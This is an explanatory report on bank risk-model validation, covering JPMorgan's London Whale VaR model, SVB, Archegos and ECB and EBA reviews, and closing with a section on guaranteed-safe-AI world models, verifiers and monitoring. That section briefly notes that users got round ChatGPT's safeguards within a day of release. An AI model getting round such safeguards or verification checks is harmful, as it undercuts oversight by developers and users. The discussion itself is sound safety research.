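JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It put most of the money into safe bonds, but a London team also traded credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays regular premiums and the seller pays out if a company defaults. In 2012 the team's portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The fullest public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which quotes the bank's own task force.

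In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets before new Basel rules raised capital requirements. Selling the positions would have been expensive. According to *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017), four US banks held about 90% of the market, so a large seller would have moved prices against itself. The traders estimated that closing 35% of the portfolio would cost as much as $516 million.

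On December 22, the head of the trading operation, Javier Martin-Artajo, sent the office's chief, Ina Drew, a plan to cut $13 billion of risk-weighted assets by the end of March. Changes to risk models would account for $7 billion of the cut, and shrinking the portfolio would account for only $2 billion. A new VaR model was the smallest of the model changes, with an estimated reduction of $500 million.

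Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed that model in about two months. He had never designed a VaR model before, and told the Senate investigators that Martin-Artajo had pressed him to finish quickly. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's employee to design the unit's own risk model, but that its policy allowed it.

On January 16, 2012, new trades pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed above its limit for four days. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer then raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when staff expected the new model to be ready. Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on the risk managers' recommendation.

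The old model could have served as a challenger. In a January 27 email, an exhibit from the hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a risk manager reported that the latest day's trading had raised VaR by about $3 million to $107.6 million under the old method. The manager also reported that VaR under the new method was $69.5 million, down $1.3 million. The two figures may not have covered exactly the same holdings, but they moved in opposite directions. The manager used the comparison to explain why the trouble with the limit would soon end.

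JPMorgan approved the new model on January 30. The model estimated the office's VaR for January 27, the first day it covered, at $66 million, half the old model's $132 million.

### What the validators knew

JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, found mathematical and operational problems before they approved the model. Staff entered data into spreadsheets by hand, a process the validators called "error prone" and required the office to automate. They also asked for plans and completion dates for the other repairs. The office never set the dates or finished the work. The task force found that neither the validators nor the office's risk managers had checked whether the office had automated the process.

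The validators also did little backtesting, because the office lacked the data. They did not compare the two models' results, although the bank usually ran an old and a new model together for several months. Hagan said the problem with the spreadsheets arose partly because he never received enough money to build a database that would feed in the trades automatically.

After the losses, the bank found calculation errors in the model and a component that the validators had never approved. Mary Pat Campbell explains in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (2016) that one formula in the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a default rate rose from 2% to 2.2%, dividing the change by the average would give a move of 9.5%, but dividing by the sum would give 4.8%. The mistake halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred. VaR also halved,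 but the task force couldn't tell exactly how much of that drop the mistake had caused.

An independent rebuild could have caught this mistake. The bigger failure was that the validators identified a dangerous process and asked for the right fix, but then let the traders use the model without it. The task force also found that some of the office's risk managers did not think they were independent enough to challenge its practices, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

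The OCC, which supervised the bank, received copies of emails about the change and asked no questions at the time. It later called the bank's management of its VaR models an unsafe and unsound practice.

### More trades, almost the same VaR

JPMorgan left the office's VaR limit at $95 million after approving the new model, although staff had recommended lowering it to $70 million. The traders were therefore $29 million under the limit, whereas the old model would have put them $37 million over it.

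The traders tripled the portfolio's net size from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Between January 27 and April 6, the old model's VaR would have risen from $132 million to $192 million, but the new model's reported VaR rose only from $66 million to $68 million. The gap would widen like this if traders chose positions to which the new model assigned unusually low risk. But two dates are thin evidence, and according to another part of the Senate report, the new model's VaR was usually 30% to 50% lower than the old model's, compared with 65% lower on April 6.

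Dimon told Congress that the new model allowed the traders to take more risk and contributed to what happened. An OCC official thought that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to cut their positions. The old model might not have forced them to, because the bank had already raised a limit in January when the traders exceeded it.

### The $6.3 billion warning

The comprehensive risk measure also showed growing risk. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe stress, at a 99% confidence level. For the London portfolio, it rose from just under $2 billion on January 4 to $3.2 billion on January 18. Technical problems then left the bank without new results for five weeks while the portfolio grew fast. The next result, based on positions from February 22, was $6.3 billion.

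When the result arrived on March 2, the office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". The head of the bank's model group, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, investigated and found that the portfolio's growth explained the result. The portfolio had grown by $33 billion, and the measure had risen by about a tenth of that. Venkatakrishnan said the office's staff had confirmed the growth, but Martin-Artajo denied it and disputed the method.

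Hagan then suggested lowering the result without changing the model or the portfolio. The comprehensive measure covered one group of positions and a different measure covered the rest. Hagan proposed dividing the positions between the groups in whatever way gave the lowest capital requirement, treating the split as a matter of labeling. In the mortgage example, this would be like choosing for each loan whichever of two formulas gave the lower risk weight. The bank didn't take the advice in its original form, according to Carrier Management (2013).

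The traders made their largest trades in the second half of March, so the warning came early enough to prevent some of the loss. Drew stopped the trading on March 23, after the portfolio broke a limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) calls this limit the only one that the office's managers heeded.

The close match between the $6.3 billion estimate and the $6.2 billion loss is partly luck. The estimate was for a severely stressed year and a smaller portfolio than the one that failed. The actual loss came in fairly calm credit markets, and it grew because other investors knew what JPMorgan held and traded against it. But the estimate was worth acting on even if the exact figure was doubtful. The measure had tripled in seven weeks, mainly because the traders had bought more.

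### Error and intent

The reports establish that the spreadsheets contained errors, the office left the required repairs unfinished, and the bank did not lower the limit. They also show that managers wanted a lower number. During the January breach, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

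It is harder to establish what people believed about the number. JPMorgan said that it wanted to meet new Basel standards and replace a model that overstated risk, not to give the traders more room. There was some evidence that the old model did overstate risk. Losses should have exceeded its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said they hadn't done so once in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that would have been about three in a million. Hagan had also written that the new method would generally produce higher estimates, and said he was very surprised by how far VaR had fallen.

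The Senate investigators concluded that lowering VaR and risk-weighted assets was a key motive, and an OCC model expert said the timing was "no coincidence". They also acknowledged that the office's staff thought credit derivatives were less risky than the existing models implied. The traders may have wanted a lower number and also sincerely believed it. Valérian sees a series of bad collective decisions rather than a dishonest trader.

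Prosecutors charged two former members of the trading team in 2013 over how they had valued the positions, not over the VaR model, and dropped the charges in 2017. JPMorgan paid regulators about $1.02 billion in penalties.

A validator shouldn't have to prove bad faith before asking for more tests. The Senate report recommended investigating any model change that substantially lowers measured risk. JPMorgan's board also asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and breaches of major limits, according to the bank's *Form 8-K* (2013).

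JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012 and later that year introduced a third one, which lowered the whole bank's VaR by about 20%. The Senate investigators saw an ongoing pattern of lowering VaR by changing models. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a better model will sometimes give a lower VaR.

### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, lowered its measured risk by changing an assumption about its depositors. When interest rates rise, a bank's existing bonds and fixed-rate loans lose value. But if depositors keep their money in the bank at the old, low rates, the bank gains from the cheap funding. The longer they stay, the more of the loss that gain offsets.

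Suppose a one-point rise in rates lowers the value of the invented bank's $1 billion of mortgages by 4%, or $40 million. If the developers assume that its $985 million of funding stays at the old rates for two years on average, the bank saves about $20 million in interest. The net loss of $20 million exceeds its $15 million of capital, so it is insolvent on the first assumption. If they assume four years instead, the saving is about $39 million and the net loss is under $1 million, so the bank appears almost perfectly hedged even though its mortgages and deposits are the same.

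The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes a change of this kind. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began assuming that deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. This lowered measured risk without removing any risk from the balance sheet. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported because deposits had grown quickly, the bank had little historical data, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner.

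The bank also switched to less conservative assumptions in its liquidity stress tests. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion after it announced a large loss on bond sales. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

The new assumption probably contributed less to Silicon Valley Bank's failure than the new VaR model did to JPMorgan's loss. Silicon Valley Bank had bought most of its bonds before April 2022, whereas JPMorgan's traders built up much of their position after the model changed. But the assumption removed a reason to sell or hedge bonds while rates were still rising. The review doesn't show that the managers knew the assumption was false. Banks routinely study how long deposits last, and they have to choose a figure. But a validator could have asked why the bank was assuming that deposits would last longer just as other banks and money market funds were starting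 to offer depositors better rates.

### Do estimates fall when banks need capital?

The two cases are famous for the size of the banks' losses, so they can't show how common the behavior is. Three statistical studies looked for it across many banks. None could observe intentions, so each tested whether low estimates appear where banks have the most to gain from them.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, studied the VaR of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. A bank close to its minimum capital has a reason to report a low VaR, and it has some room to lower the figure by changing its assumptions about volatility and correlation. If it does so, its losses should exceed its reported VaR more often.

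The study found that banks had more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. A fall of one standard deviation in the equity ratio was followed by roughly 1.3 extra exceptions, about twice the quarterly average. The effect was stronger when the financial system was under stress and at banks with larger trading businesses.

A market shock can reduce a bank's capital and also make its VaR out of date, which would produce exceptions without manipulation. To limit this problem, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. They also used the step in the Basel backtest's penalties, which changes how much a bank gains by under-reporting, and the results again pointed to capital as the motive. A shock to one bank's particular holdings could still explain part of the pattern.

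This finding is compatible with the Canadian banks' overcautious VaR, because banks may overstate VaR when capital is plentiful and become less cautious when it is short. A supervisor who judged banks by their record in calm years would then trust their estimates too much when capital is short.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison, using large corporate loans that several US banks share. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. Because the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates must come from the banks.

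Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability of default. Across a portfolio, the estimates differed between banks by up to 1 percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. The invented bank's CET1 ratio rises by more than half when its estimate falls from 2% to 1%.

Honest disagreement can't easily explain why low estimates go with low capital ratios, because it would not vary with banks' capital. The arithmetic of capital ratios can't explain it either. A low estimate reduces risk-weighted assets and so raises the ratio, which would make low estimates go with high ratios, the opposite of what Plosser and Santos found. The relationship also held when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so if optimism led some banks both to hold little capital and to expect few defaults, that optimism would have to change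 as each bank's capital changed.

Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that the estimates were less informative about risk as well as too low. If a bank had only subtracted the same amount from every estimate, the estimates would still have ranked borrowers correctly.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' default estimates with actual defaults. They used detailed German loan records from after 2007, when banks could start using internal credit models to set capital. Banks introduced the models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under the models with loans still under the standard rules.

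German supervisors had approved these models before banks used them to calculate capital requirements. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than other loans, but they defaulted more often and lost more.

The period includes the financial crisis, so even a model fitted in good faith to earlier years would have predicted too few defaults. That could explain a general shortfall, but not why the loans with lower risk weights turned out worse. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Behn, Haselmann and Vig also reported that the underestimates were larger at banks that gained more from them. Some of the effect may come from the same kind of selection as in the trading example. If loan officers prefer loans that need little capital, they will tend to make the ones whose risk the model understates, even if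 nobody has tampered with the model.

But the banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the models, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier. A validator could use interest rates as evidence without building another model. Suppose the invented bank reports a 0.5% probability of default but adds half a percentage point to its interest rate to cover defaults. If it loses 25% of each defaulted loan, that charge would cover a default rate of 2%. A bank may charge more for other reasons, such as weak competition, so the gap doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, but the validator can ask the people who set the price to explain it.

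## What has independent validation achieved since 2011?

A record of approvals can't show that validation works, because German supervisors had approved the credit models that went on to underestimate default rates. Better evidence would be errors that validators found, models that banks changed as a result, improved forecasts, or avoided losses. Nobody can directly observe avoided losses, which matter most. Errors are the easiest of these to count, but many are trivial.

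### Losses that didn't happen

Suppose the invented bank's validator persuades it to stop using the mortgage model to set capital. If house prices keep rising, the bank will seem to have held extra capital for nothing. If they fall, the bank will probably lose less than it would have, but no one can say how much less without knowing which loans it would have made under the old model.

Public inquiries can't fill this gap, because they study only failures. Suppose banks are using 200 dangerous models, and each has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster unless somebody stops it. If validators stop 90% of them, the remaining 20 will cause about four disasters instead of 40, and all four inquiries will describe validators who missed a dangerous model or failed to get it changed. If validators stop only 10%, there will be about 36 inquiries, and each will read much the same. The number of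 inquiries doesn't show how well validation works either, because nobody knows how many dangerous models there were to begin with.

Validators' own reports would be better evidence, but banks generally keep them private, for understandable reasons. A list of a lending model's faults could help borrowers exploit it or help an opponent in a lawsuit, and validators might write less frankly if they expected investors to read their work. But this secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing which banks validate their models well. Supervisors can read the reports and inspect the models, so most of the useful evidence comes from them.

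### The ECB inspects the models

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes the largest such inspection. Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all banks the ECB supervises directly. The investigations took place between 2017 and 2019, according to an ECB (2021) newsletter.

Inspectors covered nearly all the approved models for market risk and for counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. The inspection teams used the same data requests and tests everywhere, and experts from other countries checked their draft reports for consistency.

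The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as high severity, meaning one of the top two grades on a four-grade scale. They found severe problems in most investigations.

| Type of model | What inspectors examined | Investigations with a high-severity finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small businesses | Probability of default | 67% |
| Loans to households and small businesses | Loss given default | 95% |
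| Loans to larger companies and banks | Either estimate | 96% |
| Trading portfolios | VaR method | About 60% |
| Derivatives counterparties | Validation and governance | About 60% |

Many of the faults were basic. In more than half of the models for households and small businesses, inspectors criticized how well the default estimates separated risky borrowers from safe ones. Every investigation of loss given default in this group found problems with how the bank had measured its past losses. In 71% of cases, for example, banks left out the money they lose by giving a struggling borrower a lower interest rate or more time to pay, a loss that occurs even if the borrower eventually repays the whole loan.

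Another common fault is calculating an average default rate in a way that gives more weight to years with more borrowers. The ECB illustrates this with an invented bank that grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years. In the first year 25 borrowers default, or 5%, and in the last year 55 do, or 2.3%. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. If the bank instead divides all 280 defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower numbers, it gets 2.7%, because the good recent years have the most borrowers. Inspectors found this method in several investigations. The arithmetic is correct, but the rules require an average across years so that a lending boom doesn't hide an earlier bad year. A validator who repeated the developers' calculation exactly would also have got 2.7%, so that check would not have revealed the fault.

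### What changed

The ECB responded with 253 binding decisions, some still in preparation when it published the report. About 74% restricted the use of a model or adjusted its results, for example by setting a minimum for loss given default. The ECB estimated that these measures, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The median bank's CET1 ratio would fall by 0.51 percentage points. If the invented bank's risk-weighted assets rose by 12%, its ratio would fall from 7.7% to 6.9%, just below the 7% it needs.

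The ECB (2021) slightly overstated the result when it said in its press release that the review had found that banks held more risk than they had estimated. When inspectors couldn't tell how wrong an estimate was, the ECB often substituted a cautious standard value, which shows that the bank's figure was unreliable but not that the true losses would be higher. The restrictions would lapse once the bank had fixed the fault.

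But the €275 billion leaves out some of the review's effects. Some banks improved their models before the inspectors arrived, withdrew requests for approval, or gave up a model and went back to a simpler method. Some evidently did so before there were any findings, because they expected scrutiny from competent inspectors with legal powers.

### What had the banks' own validators been doing?

Supervisors had approved these models, and the banks were supposed to have validated them. Yet 95% of the investigations of loss given default for household and small-business loans still found a severe problem, so validation had probably not been working well across the industry.

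Inspectors also criticized the validators directly. In a separate review of how 55 banks governed their credit models, the ECB recorded 45 breaches of existing rules, of which 14 concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Validators often lacked suitable backtests or thresholds for when to act on a poor result, and some were not independent enough. At the eight banks with counterparty-risk models, developers still did most of the backtesting, and at four, the validators did not challenge that work enough.

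Not all 5,800 findings were necessarily validators' failures. The ECB acknowledged that some arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because nobody had explained them clearly. About 7% of the findings on household and small-business loans did not concern a binding rule. The ECB also concluded that banks could generally keep using their models.

Validators may already have known about some of the faults. The ECB used banks' internal validation results to help choose which credit models to inspect, so validators had probably complained about some of those models. The ECB's report doesn't say how many of the findings were new to the banks. It is therefore unclear how often validators missed a fault, because they lacked competence or a reason to look, and how often they reported one but lacked the influence to make the bank act.

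Supervisors could estimate how many faults both inspectors and validators missed by comparing the two groups' lists. Suppose inspectors find 24 faults in a model, which was the average for models of household and small-business loans, and the bank's validators had found 30, with 12 faults on both lists. The inspectors caught 12 of the validators' 30, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all the faults, there must be 24/0.4, or 60, in total. The two groups have found 42 between them, so about 18 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate of remaining faults is probably too low, because both groups will tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

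### Many banks, one portfolio

Supervisors can also look for errors by giving many banks the same portfolio and comparing their results, as the Basel Committee and the EBA have done. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers one such test on hypothetical trading portfolios.

The EBA (2026) reported that 43 banks took part and that the spread in their VaR estimates remained historically low. Their estimates varied more for stressed VaR, which applies market moves from a past crisis to today's holdings, and for the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and downgrades of the bonds a bank trades. Supervisors judged most of the deviations justified.

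This pattern is expected, since banks can estimate VaR from plentiful daily prices, while the other two measures depend more on choices about rare events. But it makes the results less reassuring, because banks agree best on the risks of ordinary days, and VaR models that agree closely could still all fail together, as many did in 2007.

Some disagreement between banks' results has little to do with modeling choices. The EBA also compared results under a standard method, in which regulators prescribe most of the formula, and the main part of that calculation still showed an average dispersion of 8%. Banks had converted currencies differently and sorted shares into different industry groups, the kind of mistake that an independent rebuild catches. Supervisors marked seven banks for further review.

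### Why credit estimates differ

Credit models are harder to compare because the EBA's published results mostly concern each bank's own borrowers. A bank with a higher estimated default rate may simply have riskier customers.

To allow for this, the EBA (2026) grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with more defaults tended to report higher default probabilities, but the groups overlapped widely, and the EBA concluded that risk alone did not appear to justify the spread. It named the length of banks' data, their safety margins and their calibration methods as possible causes, and plans to study them over the next few years. For loss given default, the amount of collateral explained only 15% of the variation between banks' corporate portfolios. Differences in national law may explain some of the rest, since creditors recover more in countries with efficient courts.

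Banks estimate losses on the same loans for both their published accounts and their capital requirements, and the accounting figures are usually lower. For the median bank's mortgages, the accounting default probability was 63% of the regulatory one, and the accounting loss given default was 50% of it. With those ratios, the invented bank's expected loss would be $1.25 million a year under the regulatory estimates and about $400,000 under the accounting ones. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, because the regulatory estimates include safety margins, minimum values and an allowance for downturns, while the accounting ones follow current conditions more closely.

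Supervision also narrows the spread of banks' estimates without making them more accurate. Suppose three banks estimate that they would lose 20%, 30% and 40% of a defaulted loan, and a supervisor sets a minimum of 45%. All three banks then use 45%, though none has learned anything about the loans. In the EBA's data, banks' regulatory estimates of mortgage losses, which had a 10% minimum, varied about a third as much relative to their average as the accounting estimates.

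The latest results don't show how much of the spread comes from modeling, supervision or accounting. GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA* reported on an older attempt, in which differences in balance sheets and regulation explained half of the variation in risk-weighted assets. The headline overstates the finding, because the other half may include real differences in risk that the EBA couldn't measure.

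Supervisors' judgments of individual estimates are more informative. They considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they judged about 10% to 13% to be unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. Random errors would be about as common in both directions, so the imbalance fits the evidence that banks lower their estimates to save capital. But EU law requires supervisors to correct underestimates in particular, so they may look harder for them.

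### Have forecasts improved?

Extreme default estimates have become less common. Between 2015 and 2025, the range that covers nearly all banks' average default probabilities for corporate loans shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, although the range for the middle half of banks hardly changed. Estimates of loss given default converged much less. The EBA thinks supervisors and regulators may have caused the change in default estimates, but the change began before the ECB's inspections.

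Banks' default estimates now exceed, on average, the ten-year average default rate in every type of lending the EBA compared. This is more encouraging than closer agreement, which doesn't show that estimates have become more accurate. However, conditions were fairly good for European lenders during those ten years. Default rates on most household and small-business loans have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the banks' estimates.

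Neither the ECB nor the EBA isolates the effect of validation. To do that, a researcher would need to compare similar banks with stronger and weaker validation, or the same bank before and after a period when only its validation changed. The inspected credit models are a poor sample because the ECB picked many of them for looking weak, and some would have looked better a few years later by chance.

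The market-risk inspections are more promising. The ECB inspected all 31 banks with approved models, but at different times, so someone with access to the confidential records could check whether VaR forecasts improved sooner at the banks it inspected first. But this would measure the effect of inspection by a supervisor, who can impose a penalty that a bank's own validators usually can't.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

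In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and made large bets on a few stocks through swaps. The bank paid Archegos any gain in a stock's price, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos also posted margin, a deposit to protect the bank if Archegos couldn't pay.

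Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's board commissioned from a law firm, found that the bank's risk systems had detected the danger. One measure, potential exposure, estimates how much the bank could lose if a client defaulted, excluding the most extreme 5% of outcomes. For Archegos, it reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million in August, against a limit of $20 million.

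Staff discounted these figures because they had learned that very large numbers from the model were probably wrong. The bank had changed the model in January 2020, and the new version produced some very large numbers that turned out to come from bad data. Each took a long time to check. An internal audit that October found 1,004 open limit breaches across the bank's clients, so many that the one for Archegos didn't stand out. The 824 caused by market movements had been open for an average of 100 days.

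A stress test that did not rely on the disputed model showed the same risk. In July 2020, the bank's "Severe Equity Crash" scenario implied a loss of $828 million after margin, against a limit of $250 million. The trading business argued for a milder scenario called "Bad Week", and the risk department agreed. Measured exposure fell from about three and a half times the limit to about twice, with no change in what Archegos owed or owned. Early in 2021, the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating and doubled its stress limit to $500 million.

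Collecting a larger deposit, or margin, from Archegos was the most practical remedy. In 2019 the bank had cut the margin on new swaps from about 20% of the position to 7.5%, and the dollar amount stayed fixed as the position's value changed. Suppose Archegos posts $7.5 million on a $100 million position, and the stock rises by half. The bank pays out the $50 million gain, and the margin now covers only 5% of the position. If the stock then falls by 20%, Archegos owes $30 million, and if it can't pay, the bank loses $22.5 million.

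In February 2021, software engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion of margin on its swaps if the bank applied the rules for Archegos's other account. The head of the business's own risk unit, a former salesman who had handled the Archegos account, asked for a less strict formula. The risk department had separately proposed asking Archegos for $1 billion, and the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." The bank obtained $500 million. In March, while Archegos was ignoring the new margin proposal, the bank returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to it.

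An extra $3 billion would have covered more than half of the eventual loss. If Archegos had taken its business elsewhere, the bank would also have lost less. A large demand could have set off the collapse earlier, but Archegos's positions were smaller then. One analyst feared this might happen if several banks raised margins together.

The junior risk analysts mostly saw the problem and said so, but couldn't make anyone act. The board's own report naturally concentrates on managers below the board, and says those managers never told the directors about the growing risk. It also criticizes a wider culture of aggressive risk-taking and cost-cutting. Better models might have shown a larger loss, since the standard scenarios didn't allow for a portfolio concentrated in a few stocks, but the existing numbers were bad enough to justify action.

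### What validation costs

The ECB says on-site investigations take a lot of time, effort and money, but still considers them the best way to find weaknesses in models. To complete its review, it hired consultants and moved staff from inspections of other risks. Even before the review began, it had too few inspectors to handle banks' approval requests, and banks then submitted more requests as they repaired the faults.

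Banks were originally due to finish most of a related program of model repairs by January 2022. Some did not expect to finish until 2026, and some had rebuilt and tested a model but were still waiting for permission to use it. Meanwhile, a bank may have to keep using a model that everyone agrees is worse than its replacement. JPMorgan's hurried VaR model shows the danger of approving a replacement too quickly, so the delay has some value, but a four-year queue does not make the supervisor's review correspondingly more careful.

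When the rules left a choice to the bank, the ECB often asked it to analyze, justify or document its decision rather than change the model. Some of this documentation is useful, because a validator can't challenge an assumption that nobody has written down. But a bank can close such a finding by better explaining the same estimate, so the number of closed findings is weak evidence that its models improved.

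Banks and other respondents sent the ECB 1,103 comments on its draft guide to internal models. Internal validation drew 65, the most of any general topic, although the count doesn't show how many were objections. US regulators cited reducing burden as one reason for loosening their guidance in 2026.

The most serious side effect may be that banks' models become too similar. Suppose 40 banks of equal size each misjudge their losses by about 20%. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the banks' combined estimate is typically off by 3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the combined estimate is typically off by 19%, and many banks run short of capital in the same year. A supervisor who questions every outlier may also discourage a bank that has noticed something the others missed.

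This is a weak argument for tolerating the faults the ECB found. Banks that leave out downturns or average their default rates incorrectly tend to err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out. Supervisors can require every bank to correct such mistakes and still let banks choose different data and methods where evidence is limited. But the ECB and EBA mostly treat a smaller spread as progress, and neither reports whether the banks' remaining errors have become more alike.

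## How far does this experience apply to AI world models?

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Such a proof can't cover the real world directly, so it would use a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. Like a bank's model, a world model can be wrong or be used where it doesn't apply.

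The proposals also include a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which uses the world model to work out the AI system's effects and check them against the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept either a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. They consider testing alone insufficient, because testers may miss a serious fault. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

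The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the system's outputs are safe. The assurance of safety then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

### A proof about a waterworks

Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much chlorine to add to a town's water. In the world model, 80% of the chlorine remains after an hour, so if c is the current level in milligrams per liter and u is the new dose, the next level is 0.8c + u. The specification requires the level to stay between 0.5 and 3. Nobody understands the neural network that chooses the doses, but the equipment keeps every dose between 0.1 and 0.6.

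If the level starts within the range, the lowest it can reach in the next hour is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the highest is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 = 3. The same argument applies to every later hour, so the level stays in the range and the waterworks always meets the specification, whatever the network does.

Suppose heavy rain washes rotting leaves into the river. Chlorine reacts with them to form by-products, some of them toxic. The model has no variable for by-products, so the specification can't limit them and the verifier can't check for them. The water can become unsafe to drink while the chlorine level stays between 0.5 and 3, and the proof is still correct. The mortgage model had the same kind of gap, since it had no variable for depositors withdrawing their money.

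Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. Their definition requires a world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but by-products are relevant only if someone thought to include them in the specification.

### Can a model of the world be good enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, in part by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. Chlorine breaks down faster in warm weather, so the engineers might assume only that between 50% and 80% of it survives each hour. The old proof then fails, because the level could drop to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35. If the engineers raise the minimum dose to 0.25, the lowest possible level is 0.5 again and the highest is still 3. The new proof holds for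 every survival rate in the range, without any estimate of how likely each rate is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way, since people are too complicated to predict precisely.

They also give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of error is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year of hourly doses has 8,760 steps, so the guaranteed probability is 99.1% if ε is one in a million, but only 42% if ε is one in 10,000.

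Another reply is that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system would have to predict the world well to carry out the complicated plans people fear most. This is only partly reassuring, because the model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no validator can read. A system can also do harm through plans whose effects it predicts badly.

Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also made its assumptions explicit, but outsiders worked out what was wrong with it only after the companies had failed.

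Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use and switch to a trusted backup if the model's predictions proved wrong. At the waterworks, a chlorine reading of 0.35 would trigger the switch because the model rules it out. Monitoring would miss the by-products unless the waterworks had a sensor for them.

### From power grids to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put these ideas into practice with a £59 million program, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. The program's original plan, published in early 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

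The plan changed because AI improved faster than expected. ARIA canceled a competition to develop specialized AI for the program and moved the £18 million to tools for building models and proofs. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway, and that the competition would more likely than not have ended without a winner. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the program's main application.

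Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. The program ends in late 2027. ARIA is also backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

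Software is a good place to start because its world model can be small. It may only need to describe what inputs a program can receive and what an attacker can do. An earlier US military program showed that this can work. According to Ammann, its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. For climate or economic models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. That is a much weaker guarantee, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as the mortgage model was.

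Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still need to check the model. Ammann expects that as verification expands, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will then have to audit carefully.

### Who has compared AI with bank models?

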